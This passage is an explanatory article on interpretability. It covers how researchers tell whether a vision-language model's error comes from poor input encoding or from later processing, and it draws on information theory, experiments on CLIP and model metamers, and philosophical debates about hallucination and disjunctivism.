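# Attributing neural network errors to input representation or to later internal processing

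## How a wrong answer can arise at different stages of a network

The early stages of a neural network turn the input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into long lists of numbers, and the later stages transform those numbers into an answer. When the answer is wrong, the early stages may have encoded the input badly, or the later stages may have processed that encoding incorrectly. Attributing the error means finding out which of these happened. Much of the recent work on this problem concerns vision-language models (VLMs), which answer text questions about images.

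*Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a vision-language model that is shown a photograph of a red traffic light and answers "green" when asked for the light's colour. Perhaps the network never encoded the red, so nothing in its internal values distinguishes this light from a green one. Or perhaps it encoded the red, but the computation that produced the answer didn't use it. The answer is the same in both cases, so it can't show on its own where the error arose.

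An encoding failure is an error in which the input representation (the internal values that stand for the input at a stated early boundary in the network) lacks information needed for the right answer. A use failure is an error in which that information is present but does not determine the answer. Both definitions depend on a stated test for presence, because the network's internal values are unlabeled and two tests can disagree. Papers use similar pairs of terms that are not exact synonyms. Veikherman and colleagues write of visual-representation and visual-utilization failures, while *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) uses the terms perceptual and cognitive failures.

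### From photograph to word

Most openly available VLMs chain a vision encoder, a projector and a language model. The model first cuts the image into small squares called patches. Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, train their models on images of 224 by 224 pixels, cut into a 16 by 16 grid of 256 patches, each 14 by 14 pixels. At this point a patch is only its pixel values, 588 of them across three colour channels.

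The vision encoder converts each patch into a vector (an ordered list of numbers) over many layers, 27 in the encoder that Brown and colleagues use. Information passes between patches in these layers, so the vector for a patch on the lit lamp can reflect the housing around it and the road behind it as well as the lamp's own colour.

The language model cannot take in these vectors directly, so a projector, usually a small separate network, converts them first. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a widely used family of open models whose projector has two layers and compresses each two-by-two block of neighbouring vectors into one. A grid of 256 patches would then yield 64 vectors. The projector's outputs are the visual tokens, which the language model handles much as it handles words.

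The language model then receives a single sequence, normally the visual tokens followed by the question. A text position can draw only on earlier positions, and the visual tokens cannot draw on the question. Veikherman and colleagues point out that the values at the visual tokens therefore depend on the image alone, at every layer. Asking about the traffic light does not change how the model encodes it. The question can only affect what later positions take from the visual tokens.

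Finally, an output layer uses the last position's vector to give a score (a logit) to every entry in the model's vocabulary. A standard function turns the scores into probabilities, and a decoding rule chooses one entry. The simplest rule chooses the entry with the highest score, in which case "green" appeared because it scored higher than "red". Other rules draw at random according to the probabilities, so "red" may have had the higher score and still not been drawn. For this reason, Boman (2026) treats selection as a separate stage in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference*. An experimenter can hold the scores fixed, change only the decoding rule and see whether the error goes away.

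The colour red can be lost at several points along this route. Theodoridis and colleagues list the main ones: the vision encoder may encode it poorly or not at all, the projector may degrade it, the language model may receive it but not use it, or several of these may combine. An object's small size alone can cause the first kind of loss. In their simulated street scenes, a traffic barrel 30 metres away covers 34 by 43 pixels of a frame 1,920 pixels wide. If that frame is shrunk to a width of 224 pixels, the barrel is about four pixels across, well inside a single patch. The language model cannot recover detail lost in resizing, although it may still guess correctly from the surroundings.

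### Layers, hidden states and the residual stream

A language model of this kind is a transformer, a stack of layers with the same design. Each layer takes in one vector for each position in the sequence and outputs an updated vector for each. The vector at a given position after a given layer is called a hidden state. The largest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, has 48 layers, and each hidden state consists of 1,600 numbers.

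Two kinds of computation take place inside a layer. Attention moves information between positions: as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) explains, each attention unit weights the current and earlier positions, gathers information from them accordingly and writes the result to the current position. The other kind, a small network known as an MLP, works on each position separately. Neither replaces the vector it starts from. Each adds its result to that vector, so that the hidden state at a position is a running sum:

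final hidden state = starting vector + (attention₁ + MLP₁) + (attention₂ + MLP₂) + …

The formula leaves out some rescaling steps, as does the account in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025). The running sum is called the residual stream, and later papers usually credit this description of transformers to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). *Tracr* (2023) compares the stream to a memory that earlier layers use to pass information to later ones.

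In a use failure, the network represents the right information but does not use it to produce the answer. Each position has its own stream, and only the stream at the last position produces the answer. The streams of the lamp's visual tokens can therefore carry "red" from the first layer to the last without affecting the answer, if attention never moves that information to the last position. The information may also need more than one step to get there. Theodoridis and colleagues cite work on attention patterns in which the last position draws mainly on text positions, which suggests that image information travels through the question's words. Even if "red" reaches the last position, contributions there add up, so a small contribution towards "red" can be outweighed by a larger one towards "green" from another source, such as a habit of wording that the model learned from text.

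### The same route for text

A text model also converts its input before the first layer, but it uses a tokeniser and an embedding table instead of a vision encoder and projector. The tokeniser splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 entries, and its tokeniser splits "GPT" into "G" and "PT". Each token has an ID number, and the table maps each ID to a vector called the token embedding. The sequence of embeddings is the usual choice of input representation for text. The layers, scores and decoding rule then work as they do in a VLM.

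The layers receive a single vector for "PT", with no separate positions for "P" and "T". As in the traffic-light problem, the question is whether a spelling error comes from this input representation or from later computation.

Longer answers add a complication that doesn't arise with the one-word answer "green". Boman describes generation as a loop in which the model appends each chosen token to the sequence and computes the next one from the extended sequence. By the tenth word, the input includes nine words the model generated. An error in the tenth word may be consistent with an earlier mistake in the answer, in which case its source is neither the encoding of the original prompt nor the computation at the tenth step.

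### Three ways of looking inside

The output does not settle where the fault lies, so researchers examine or alter the values in between, mostly with three methods.

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as the colour of the light, from a network's internal values. Researchers use it to test whether those values contain information about the property in a form that a simple classifier can extract.

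The logit lens passes the hidden state from a middle layer directly through the model's own output layer, skipping the remaining layers. This shows which words already score highest at that depth.

Activation patching copies internal values from one run of the network (the donor) into another (the recipient), then continues the computation. This tests whether those values affect the answer.

For the traffic light, a probe would learn to separate red lights from green ones using the visual tokens of many labelled photographs. The logit lens would show whether the lamp's visual tokens rank "red" above "green". For patching, one could take a photograph of a red light that the model gets right, copy its lamp tokens into the failed run, and see whether the answer changes to "red".

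A tutorial from the research group Bau Lab notes that each probe needs a predefined set of labels, whereas the logit lens works without an external classifier. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, who introduced the lens in the 2020 post *interpreting GPT*, warned that hidden states probably hold information that no ranking of words would reveal. If the lens fails to show "red", that is therefore weak evidence that the information is missing. Probes and the lens only read values, so neither can establish by itself that the model uses what it finds. Patching gives more direct evidence of use because it changes the values.

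### Why the repair depends on the diagnosis

The two failures are equally bad for a passenger in a car that runs a red light, and Theodoridis and colleagues concede that they look much the same from outside. The difference becomes apparent when someone tries to fix the model.

Fixing an encoding failure requires a better vision encoder or a clearer input. Brown and colleagues make the input clearer by doubling the image's width and height to 448 pixels before testing their models. This raises the number of visual tokens from 256 to 1,024, which helps because reading text and charts requires fine detail. If the visual tokens already contain the needed information, such as the color red, improving the encoder may help little. Veikherman and colleagues argue that fixing failures to use encoded evidence requires better ways to locate it and route it into the answer. Theodoridis and colleagues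 suggest changing how training aligns visual features with language.

A successful repair is some evidence of where the fault lay, but not proof. For example, a sharper image might correct a use failure, which by definition is an error made when the signal was present, by strengthening a signal that had been too weak to determine the output.

### Where the input representation ends

Researchers draw the line between input representation and later processing in quite different places, not always near the projector's output, as the discussion so far has assumed. Veikherman and colleagues look for evidence in the visual tokens at all layers of the language model, so they count the language model's own processing of those tokens as encoding. Theodoridis and colleagues draw the line at the model's last layer. They define a failure as perceptual if a linear probe cannot find the needed information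 there, regardless of where it was lost.

A result from Theodoridis and colleagues shows that the classification of an error can depend on where the boundary is drawn. They tested whether small VLMs encode the direction in which a pedestrian or a bicycle is facing. In Ovis2.5, at distances of 5 and 10 metres, probes recovered the direction well from the vision encoder, provided that they kept the left and right parts of the image separate. Probes on the language model's layers, which read an average over the image together with the last position, did poorly. The researchers conclude that the language model is the main bottleneck for orientation at short range. A wrong answer here is a use failure if the boundary is the vision encoder's output, since the information was available there and the rest of the network did not use it, but the same error is perceptual if the boundary is the last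 layer.

Some architectures make the source of an error harder to locate because the image enters the language model more than once. Qwen3-VL adds extra visual features, taken from three intermediate levels of the vision encoder, to the hidden states of the first three language-model layers. The design comes from an earlier model, DeepStack, in which the later entries carry a higher-resolution view of the image. Du, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, tested which entry the answer depends on. They recoloured one object at a time from red to blue, in 128 edits of 64 photographs, and gave the recoloured version to the main entry only or to the later entries only, a form of activation patching. In DeepStack, editing only the later entries changed 63% of the answers about the object, while editing only the main entry changed 5%. In two sizes of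 Qwen3-VL, editing only the main entry changed 65 to 74% of the answers, and editing only the later entries changed none.

An investigator might check the visual tokens at DeepStack's main entry, find "red" clearly encoded, and report a use failure. The report could be wrong, because the answer may have followed a faulty encoding that entered a few layers later. Checking the encoding at a boundary can support an attribution only if every path from the image to the answer crosses that boundary.

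Other models have no encoder output to separate encoding from later processing, so the two cannot simply be treated as different components. *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026) describes encoder-free vision-language models, which feed pixel patches directly to the language model. The language model then has to learn to encode images in the same layers that process text. Brown and colleagues call the first layer in which visual and text tokens can interact the "fusion boundary", and they find that visual encoding can happen on either side of it. Parameters reserved for vision helped about as much inside the language model's earliest layers as in a separate encoder placed before them.

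The boundaries between components may not be visible in measurements, even when the components are separate on the diagram. Theodoridis and colleagues report that they largely could not tell from their layer-by-layer probe results where the encoder stopped and the projector or language model began. Boman, writing about text models, says that stage boundaries are modelling choices, useful to the extent that they support reproducible measurements and interventions.

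Whether an error counts as an encoding failure or a use failure depends on where the investigator draws the boundary between the two. If the boundary is at the raw pixels, the red is certainly there, so the wrong answer about the traffic light can only be a use failure. If it is at the output scores, and "red" counts as encoded only when it ranks first, the same error is an encoding failure unless an unlucky random draw produced it. The claim that "the model encoded red but did not use it" is therefore incomplete unless it names the boundary, for instance the visual tokens as they enter the language model, and the test that found the red there.

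## When two inputs share the same internal state

A cut is a set of internal values through which every path from the input to the answer passes. If the image enters the language model only once, the visual tokens and the question's token embeddings together form a cut there. The visual tokens alone aren't enough, because the question reaches the answer by another path. Deeper in the model, the hidden states at all positions after a given layer form a cut. The hidden state at the last position usually isn't a cut by itself, because later layers can still use the other positions. After the final layer it is, because it is the output layer's only input.

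Let x be the input and s(x) the state at a cut. The weights do not change between runs, and nothing from x reaches the answer by another route, so the later stages amount to a function g of the state:

answer = g(s(x), r)

Here r stands for the random draws that some decoding rules make, which do not depend on the input. Anyone who knows s(x) therefore learns nothing more about the answer from x itself. In statistical terms, the state "screens off" the input from the output:

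P(answer | s, x) = P(answer | s)

Two inputs that produce the same internal state are equally likely to lead to any given answer. If the decoding rule always picks the highest-scoring word, they get the same answer every time.

### Two senses of a common proximal cause

In the strict sense, two outcomes have a common proximal cause when both runs reach the same state at a cut, or states that agree in the part relevant to the task. The cause is proximal because it comes after everything that differed in the two inputs and before the answer. If a red light in fog and a green light in glare produced identical visual tokens, the model would give the same answer to the same question about either one.

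In the looser sense, errors share a cause when one feature or component drives many of them, even if the internal states differ from run to run. For example, a projector that gave red and green nearly the same direction could cause wrong answers about thousands of photographs without producing two identical states. Comparing states can establish a shared cause in the strict sense, but the looser sense requires evidence about the component, such as finding that altering it removes the errors together.

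### Why a collision forces an error

A collision occurs when inputs x₁ and x₂ need different answers, y₁ and y₂, but produce the same internal state, s(x₁) = s(x₂). If the later stages are deterministic, they return the same answer for both inputs, so at least one output is wrong whatever function g they compute.

Random decoding does not help on average. Suppose the later stages output y₁ with probability p₁ and y₂ with probability p₂. These probabilities are the same for both inputs because the inputs share an internal state. Since p₁ + p₂ is at most 1, the two error probabilities, 1 − p₁ and 1 − p₂, add up to at least 1. Retraining the later stages can shift the error from one input to the other but cannot remove it.

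Exact collisions occur, often before the first layer. Shrinking two different photographs can produce identical pixels. Boman notes that text normalisation is one reason tokenisation may not be one-to-one. A tokeniser that lowercases all text produces the same tokens for "Polish" and "polish", so no later stage can recover which one the user typed.

A collision is an extreme case of a general limit on processing. The mutual information I(X;Y) measures how much X reduces uncertainty about Y. It equals H(Y) − H(Y|X), where H is entropy, the average uncertainty in bits. The data processing inequality, as Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, state it, holds for any function t:

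I(t(X);Y) ≤ I(X;Y)

In words, computing on data cannot increase the information it holds about something else. If Y is the true colour of the traffic light, the inequality applies at each stage in turn:

I(answer;Y) ≤ I(s(X);Y) ≤ I(X;Y)

Information about the colour that is gone at the cut is gone for good.

### Dividing a total of errors

Suppose a model receives 50 red lights and 50 green lights as inputs, and its state at the cut can take only three values, A, B and C.

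| Code | Red lights | Green lights | Best answer | Errors with that answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 0 | red | 0 |
| B | 10 | 15 | green | 10 |
| C | 0 | 35 | green | 0 |

Without the code, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about the colour. Codes A and C each determine the colour. Code B, which covers a quarter of the lights, leaves 0.97 bits of uncertainty, so the average remaining uncertainty is 0.24 bits and the code holds 0.76 bits of information about the colour. The best possible rule for turning codes into answers gets 10 lights wrong.

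A model that errs on 30 lights therefore makes 20 more errors than the minimum, and better later stages could in principle remove those 20. Assigning individual errors to a cause is harder. Suppose the model always answers "red" for code B, so it gets all 15 green lights with that code wrong. The other 15 errors must fall on lights with code A or C. Each of these codes corresponds to a single colour, so a deterministic rule would get all the lights with a given code right or all of them wrong. The 15 errors can therefore only come from random draws, and each is a use failure because the code was enough to identify the colour.

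The errors under code B can't be separated this way. The model made 15 errors where the minimum is 10, so 5 are in excess, but the 15 lights share one code, so there is no way to tell which 10 errors were unavoidable. The best reader would have got different lights wrong, the 10 red ones that this model got right. The total still divides into 10 and 20, although some individual errors can't be assigned to either part.

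The number of encoding failures also depends on how they are defined. If an error counts whenever the code does not determine the colour, all 15 errors under code B are encoding failures. If we count only the minimum number of errors that the code makes unavoidable, there are 10.

### States that almost never coincide

The internal state of a real network consists of hundreds or thousands of numbers that can vary almost continuously, and two states practically never match exactly. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves a version of this for text models: with probability one, a standard transformer gives any two different prompts different hidden states at the last position. A map that never sends two inputs to the same output is called injective.

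In their proof, Nikolaou and colleagues treat the distance between the two prompts' states as a function of the network's weights. For a transformer with smooth activation functions, this function is analytic, so it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of volume zero. They rule out the first possibility by constructing one choice of weights that gives the two prompts different states, in which the last position attends almost entirely to the first token where the prompts differ. Weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution fall outside a volume-zero set with probability one, and the researchers show that a finite number of ordinary gradient-descent steps does not move them into it.

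They also searched for collisions among 100,000 prompts, or about five billion pairs, and found none in any model or layer they tested. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair of last-position states was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.620 apart after the last, while the threshold for a collision was one millionth. In GPT-2 Small, an algorithm with access to the hidden states at every position of one layer recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each without error.

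Collisions are still possible by design. For example, if two vocabulary entries have identical embeddings, the model cannot distinguish them in any later layer. Coarse rounding can also cause collisions. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) found none at full precision or with hidden states rounded to 8 bits, but a modest number at 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers. It also proves that if the closest two states are a distance m apart, a disturbance that moves each state by less than m/2 cannot merge them.

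These results concern text, and Nikolaou and colleagues leave open whether they extend to vision transformers. Such an extension would create a problem for attribution. If every photograph had its own state, a reader with unlimited capacity could in principle look up the right colour for each one. No information would strictly be lost, so every error would be a use failure, just as when the boundary is at the raw pixels. Nikolaou and colleagues accept a similar consequence for text, arguing that missing information is not the reason when a probe fails.

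That conclusion holds for mutual information, which assumes a decoder with no limits, but the later stages of a network do have limits. If they magnify the difference between two states by at most a factor L, then states a distance d apart produce scores at most L × d apart. When d is tiny, the later stages can rank "red" first for one state and "green" first for the other only if they are extremely sensitive to differences near those states. A near-collision therefore makes it difficult, but not impossible, for the network to get both answers right.

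### What a limited reader can extract

Xu and colleagues replace the unlimited reader with a stated family V of allowed predictors, such as all linear classifiers. Each predictor f assigns probabilities to the possible values of Y, either after seeing x or with no input at all, written ∅. The remaining uncertainty is the lowest average penalty that any member of the family can reach:

H_V(Y|X) = minimum over f in V of the average of −log f[x](y)

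The usable information, or V-information, is the improvement that the input brings:

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X)

With equal numbers of red and green lights, the uncertainty about a light's colour without input is 1 bit. If the best linear classifier gives the true colour a probability of 0.9 for every light, 0.15 bits of uncertainty remain, so the visual tokens hold 0.85 bits of information that a linear classifier can use. If the probability is 0.6, the usable information is only 0.26 bits. When V contains every possible function, V-information equals mutual information.

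Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase as a network processes its input. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. The ciphertext determines the plain text, so a reader with unlimited computing power learns as much from one as from the other, but ordinary language-processing functions can extract almost nothing from the ciphertext and a good deal from the decrypted message. *Data Checklist* (2024) points out that this does not violate the data processing inequality, because decryption makes existing information easier to use without adding any.

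If linear readers score low at the vision encoder's output, the colour information may be gone, or it may be present in a form that later layers can still decode. A very powerful family of readers may extract colour information that the later stages could never have used. For attribution, the most relevant family would contain the functions that the later stages could compute, and a linear classifier is only a stand-in for that family.

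V-information is easier to estimate than mutual information, which is hard to estimate from samples of high-dimensional data. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the estimation error of V-information. For typical families that are not too complex, the bound shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of samples.

There is also a version for single items, which *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) restates. It compares the probability of the true answer with and without the input:

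PVI(x→y) = −log f[∅](y) + log f′[x](y)

Here f is the best predictor without input and f′ the best predictor with it. In the three-code example, green is 60% likely and red 40% likely given code B, while each is 50% likely without the code. A green light with code B therefore scores +0.26 bits, and a red one scores −0.32 bits because the reader would have done better to ignore the code. The two lights share the same internal state but score differently because the score depends on the true colour as well as on the encoding. It therefore cannot be used to identify which errors under code B were unavoidable either.

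*Lost in Embeddings* (2025) tests the projector by training a separate network to reconstruct the vision encoder's vectors, rather than an answer, from the projector's output. The squared error for each image patch shows where detail has become hard to recover. Like any network trained to read a representation, this one may fail to recover information that is still present, and some of the detail it cannot restore may be irrelevant to the question.

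### Images that CLIP encodes alike

The best-known search for near-collisions concerns CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to give matching images and captions similar vectors. Many VLMs have used its image encoder. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) searched two large image collections for pairs whose CLIP vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.95, where 1 means the same direction, but whose vectors from DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without text, had a similarity below 0.6. The resulting benchmark has 150 of these "CLIP-blind pairs", with simple questions such as whether a dog faces left or right.

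A model earned credit for a pair only if it answered correctly for both images, so a model that gave the same answer for both would get no credit. People answered 95.7% of the individual questions correctly. Of the VLMs, only the versions of GPT-4V and Gemini available at the time got more than 25% of pairs right, the rate expected from guessing.

The researchers suggested that the CLIP encoder was the bottleneck. Li, Koh and Du (2024), in *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP*, pointed out that the search had compared CLIP's summary vector, one vector for the whole image, but LLaVA-1.5, one of the tested models, instead takes in 576 patch vectors from the same encoder. The summary vector is therefore not a cut in LLaVA-1.5. Two images can have nearly identical summary vectors and still reach the language model as clearly different inputs.

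Li and colleagues tested this with pairs of photographs that differ only in whether one object is to the left or right of another. CLIP matched both photographs to the right captions in 1.9% of pairs, while LLaVA-1.5, which uses the same frozen encoder, did so in 93.2%. The two models differ in many other ways, so a second experiment provides stronger evidence. In it, they trained a version of LLaVA-1.5 that received only the summary vector. Its pair accuracy was 8.7%, against 68.9% for a comparable version with the patch vectors.

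The patches evidently contained the detail, at least for left and right. The evidence is less clear for the CLIP-blind pairs. When Li and colleagues converted the benchmark to caption matching, LLaVA-1.5 got 36.0% of pairs right and CLIP got 14.0%. The encoder had kept more information than CLIP's own score indicated, but LLaVA-1.5 still failed on most pairs, and those failures could come from either the encoder or later processing.

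*Eyes Wide Shut?* also offers evidence for a common cause in the looser sense. LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP both use the CLIP encoder, and their scores across nine categories of visual detail, such as orientation and counting, had correlations above 0.7 with CLIP's own scores. A weakness in the shared encoder would explain this, but so would some categories being hard for any model. *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training* (2026), which still uses the caption-matching version of the benchmark, warns that each category has only 15 pairs, so one pair changes a category's score by 6.67 points. *un²CLIP* (2025) reports that fine-tuning CLIP encoders to capture more visual detail raises their average score on this version, which fits the view that the original encoders left out some of that detail.

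### Metamers and excessive invariance

Two inputs with nearly the same internal state are easier to construct than to find. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) recorded an image classifier's internal values at one stage for a natural image. They then adjusted random noise, keeping the network's weights fixed, until it produced nearly the same values at that stage. The resulting image, called a model metamer, was different from the original, but its values at later stages also matched, and the network assigned it to the same class.

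People then sorted natural images and metamers into 16 categories. They did fairly well on metamers from early stages, but their accuracy declined with depth and came close to chance at the latest stages, where many metamers looked like noise. The pattern held for all ten standard vision networks tested, and two speech-recognition networks showed a similar decline. Some changes to training or architecture made the metamers easier to recognise, but in every network those from late stages remained much harder to recognise than natural images. If the right answer for a noise-like image is "no object", the collision result applies almost directly, so the network cannot easily be right about both the metamer and the original. The method also shows at which stage the difference between the two disappears, but not how often ordinary photographs produce internal states this similar.

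Two images can also share the internal values that determine a network's answer but differ in its other values. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) describes an image classifier whose original input can be computed exactly from its final layer. That layer consists of 1,000 class scores and a much larger set of remaining numbers, which do not affect the classification. The researchers combined the scores of one image with the remaining numbers of another and ran the network backwards. The resulting pictures looked like the second image but had exactly the class scores of the first. The classifier's error rate on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, was 29.5%, close to the 30.4% of the widely used ResNet18.

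Jacobsen and colleagues call this excessive invariance, meaning that the output stays the same even though content that matters for the task has changed. If the boundary between representation and later processing is drawn at the class scores, the two pictures have identical representations and the error is an encoding failure. If the boundary is drawn at the whole final layer, all the information is still present there, so the same error is a use failure.

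The researchers trace the problem to the usual training objective, cross-entropy, which trains a network to predict the labels but not to use everything in the input that depends on the class. In a synthetic task with two nested spheres, their classifier reached 100% accuracy, yet they could move points from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing its prediction. A second classifier, trained on the numbers the first had ignored, did not have this weakness. Attempts to make networks more robust can make the problem worse. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) found that classifiers trained to resist small changes to the input were more vulnerable to changes that alter the correct answer but not the classifier's output.

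### Networks without a convenient cut

Feather and colleagues made metamers only at stages where all branches of a network converge. Many networks have skip connections, which carry values around a layer, so two inputs can match at the layer's output and still differ in the values that bypass it. In a transformer, the residual stream adds the two together, so the complete set of hidden states between layers is a cut, meaning that every path from input to output passes through it. The output of a single attention unit or MLP is not a cut. DeepStack has longer skips because image features enter at several layers, so a cut at an early layer must also include the features that enter later.

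In some VLMs, language-model layers at many depths read the vision encoder's output directly through cross-attention, instead of receiving visual tokens in the language model's sequence. The encoder's full output and the question still form a cut, because every path from the image passes through that output. The hidden states halfway up the language model do not form a cut, because later layers read the encoder's output again. An investigator can restore the cut by adding the encoder's output to those hidden states, but two images can then share the same state only if they already shared the same encoder output. This cut therefore cannot show what the first half of the language model lost.

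In an encoder-free model, the hidden states at all positions form a cut after every layer, and the architecture gives no reason to prefer one cut over another. Extracting the colour may take a powerful probe at an early cut but only a linear classifier at a later one.

In every architecture, a cut at a later word has to cover the words already generated as well as the image and the question. Two runs on the same photograph start from the same state, but a random draw may make one answer begin with "The light is red" and the other with "The light is green". The states differ from that word on, and each run may then give advice consistent with its opening words, to stop in one case and to drive on in the other, even though both encoded the photograph identically.

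## Philosophical accounts of perceptual error and its causes

Two runs of a network that reach the same state at a cut are equally likely to produce any given answer. Philosophers of perception have long debated a similar claim about people, that an accurate perception and a hallucination must be experiences of the same kind if the same brain activity comes just before both. The debate is relevant to explaining errors because what happens inside a perceiver is distinct from whether the perceiver is right about the world.

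### Illusion, hallucination and misjudgement

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Disjunctive Theory of Perception* (2009) distinguishes accurate perception from illusion and hallucination. In an illusion, a person sees a real object that looks other than it is. In the Müller-Lyer figure, for example, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. In a hallucination, the object that the person seems to see isn't there, as when someone looks at a real table and seems to see a pink rat on it. A misjudgement is a wrong conclusion, which a person can reach even when things look exactly as they are, as when a shopper sees the yellow colour and oval shape of a wax lemon and takes it for fruit.

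A person can experience an illusion without making a false judgement. Someone who has measured the Müller-Lyer lines no longer believes that they differ in length, but they still look unequal. Philosophers disagree about which errors belong to perception and which to judgement. Charles Travis denies that experience represents the world as being a particular way. He holds that the senses only bring our surroundings into view, and that mistakes arise when we try to work out what is there.

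Illusions and misjudgements do not correspond exactly to encoding failures and use failures. The shopper who takes a wax lemon for a real one sees its colour and shape correctly, so the mistake is a misjudgement. But if the wax is good enough, the light that reaches the shopper's eyes is the same as the light from a real lemon, and no amount of careful thought about that one glance would reveal the difference. The information needed for the right answer is missing, so this is an encoding failure by the definition used so far.

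### The causal argument from hallucination

Disjunctivists hold that accurate perceptions and hallucinations are different kinds of experience, even when the person having them can't tell them apart. The name comes from J. M. Hinton, who read "I seem to see a flash of light" as short for the either-or statement "Either I see a flash of light, or I have an illusion of one." Many disjunctivists are naïve realists, who believe that when someone sees a lemon, the lemon itself is part of the experience. Since no lemon is part of the experience when someone hallucinates one, naïve realists conclude that the two experiences must differ in kind.

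Howard Robinson's causal argument is an influential objection to this view. It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. For every perception there could be a hallucination with the same proximate cause, meaning the brain activity immediately before the experience.
2. The same proximate cause always produces the same kind of immediate effect.
3. So the perception and the matching hallucination are experiences of the same kind.

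Few philosophers dispute that a matching hallucination is possible in principle. A surgeon with perfect control over someone's optic nerves could presumably produce the same activity as a real lemon does. Disjunctivists instead reject the principle that the same cause must have the same effect.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disjunctivism* adapts a counterexample from Fred Dretske. If forgers copied the machine that prints a country's banknotes, their notes would be counterfeit even though the same process printed them. M. G. F. Martin and other naïve realists make a similar claim about seeing. They say some effects depend constitutively on an object, meaning that the object is part of what the effect is. On this view, the experience of seeing a lemon requires a lemon, so the same brain activity without one produces something else.

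Opponents reply with a narrower principle. A. D. Smith grants that some mental states may depend on the wider world, but insists that experiences with the same immediate cause have the same sensory character, meaning that they feel the same. Robinson adds that if brain processes were not enough to generate experience, it would be a mystery why lifelike hallucinations occur at all. The disagreement is then about whether the immediate cause determines how an experience feels, in the way that the printing process determines a banknote's paper and ink but not its legal standing.

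In *Naïve Realism, Hallucination, and Causation*, Moran points out a gap in the naïve realist's reply. Suppose a surgeon stimulates the brain of a person standing in front of a clock, causing an experience of just such a clock. The clock is present and the brain activity is right, yet the person is having what philosophers call a veridical hallucination. The presence of an object is therefore not enough for a person to see it.

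Requiring that the clock cause the experience doesn't help. The clock might cause it by striking three and so reminding the surgeon to begin, but the person still wouldn't see the clock. Moran concludes that the object has to cause the experience in the standard way, through the eyes and the usual pathways. Moran admits that "standard" is notoriously hard to define, although people seem to sort cases like these easily.

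### The reverse causal argument and screening off

Another version of the causal argument, called the reverse causal argument, grants that seeing a lemon requires a lemon and starts from hallucination instead. Hallucinating seems to require nothing outside the head. If so, the right brain activity produces an experience of the hallucinatory kind whatever the surroundings. The same activity occurs when someone sees a real lemon, so that person must also be having an experience of the hallucinatory kind. This argument doesn't depend on the principle that disjunctivists reject, because it assumes only that hallucination requires nothing beyond the right brain activity.

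The conclusion leads to what philosophers call the screening-off problem. Whatever makes a hallucinated lemon look yellow and oval is also present when the lemon is real. If it is enough to explain how things look in the hallucination, it should also be enough when the lemon is real, so the real lemon seems to add nothing to the explanation. The factor nearer to the experience screens off the more distant one, much as a network's state at a cut screens off the input from the answer.

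Martin replies that a shared property doesn't always make a special one redundant. An unattended bag in an airport causes a security alert whether or not it contains a bomb. But it has this effect only because some unattended bags contain bombs, so the fact that it is unattended explains the alert only through that connection to bombs. Similarly, someone who is afraid of spiders shrieks at a hallucinated spider because they can't tell the hallucination from seeing a real one, which would make them shriek.

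For this reply to work, Martin has to deny that the shared property has any explanatory power of its own. He therefore holds that nothing can be said about the mental character of matching hallucinations except that they can't be distinguished by reflection from the corresponding perception. Many critics find this description too minimal. Susanna Siegel gives the example of a hallucinating dog, which can't reflect on its experiences. The dog therefore can't know by reflection that it isn't seeing a tomato, but it doesn't follow that it is hallucinating one. Martin answers that he means indiscriminability in an impersonal sense, which doesn't depend on the abilities of a particular person or animal.

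Moran instead rejects the assumption that brain activity is enough for hallucination. On this view, a hallucinatory experience essentially has a non-standard cause, so someone who sees a lemon in the ordinary way cannot also be having one. *Anomalous Disjunctivism* proposes a related solution, in which the same proximate cause can produce either a perception or a hallucination, and a hallucination occurs only if perception has failed.

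Robinson objects to the idea that the same brain activity has different effects in perception and hallucination, because the activity would somehow have to "know" how it had come about. In *Reply to Nathan* (2005) he also rejects as ad hoc the suggestion that veridical hallucinations involve an additional mechanism. The objection has less force if the kind of an experience depends on its history, as whether a banknote is counterfeit does, because the brain then has nothing to detect. But a difference that exists only in the history of an experience can't explain a difference in what the person says or does next, just as a forged note works in a vending machine if the genuine one does.

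John McDowell's disjunctivism is mainly about knowledge. When it appears to someone that there is a lemon on the table, McDowell says, this is either a mere appearance or the fact itself "making itself perceptually manifest". The experience puts the person in a position to know that the lemon is there only in the second case. This blocks a sceptical argument that perception gives us no knowledge of the world because it is the same kind of experience as hallucination, which gives us none. Epistemological disjunctivism, which concerns only knowledge, can allow that perception and hallucination are alike in other respects.

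### Burge's proximality principle

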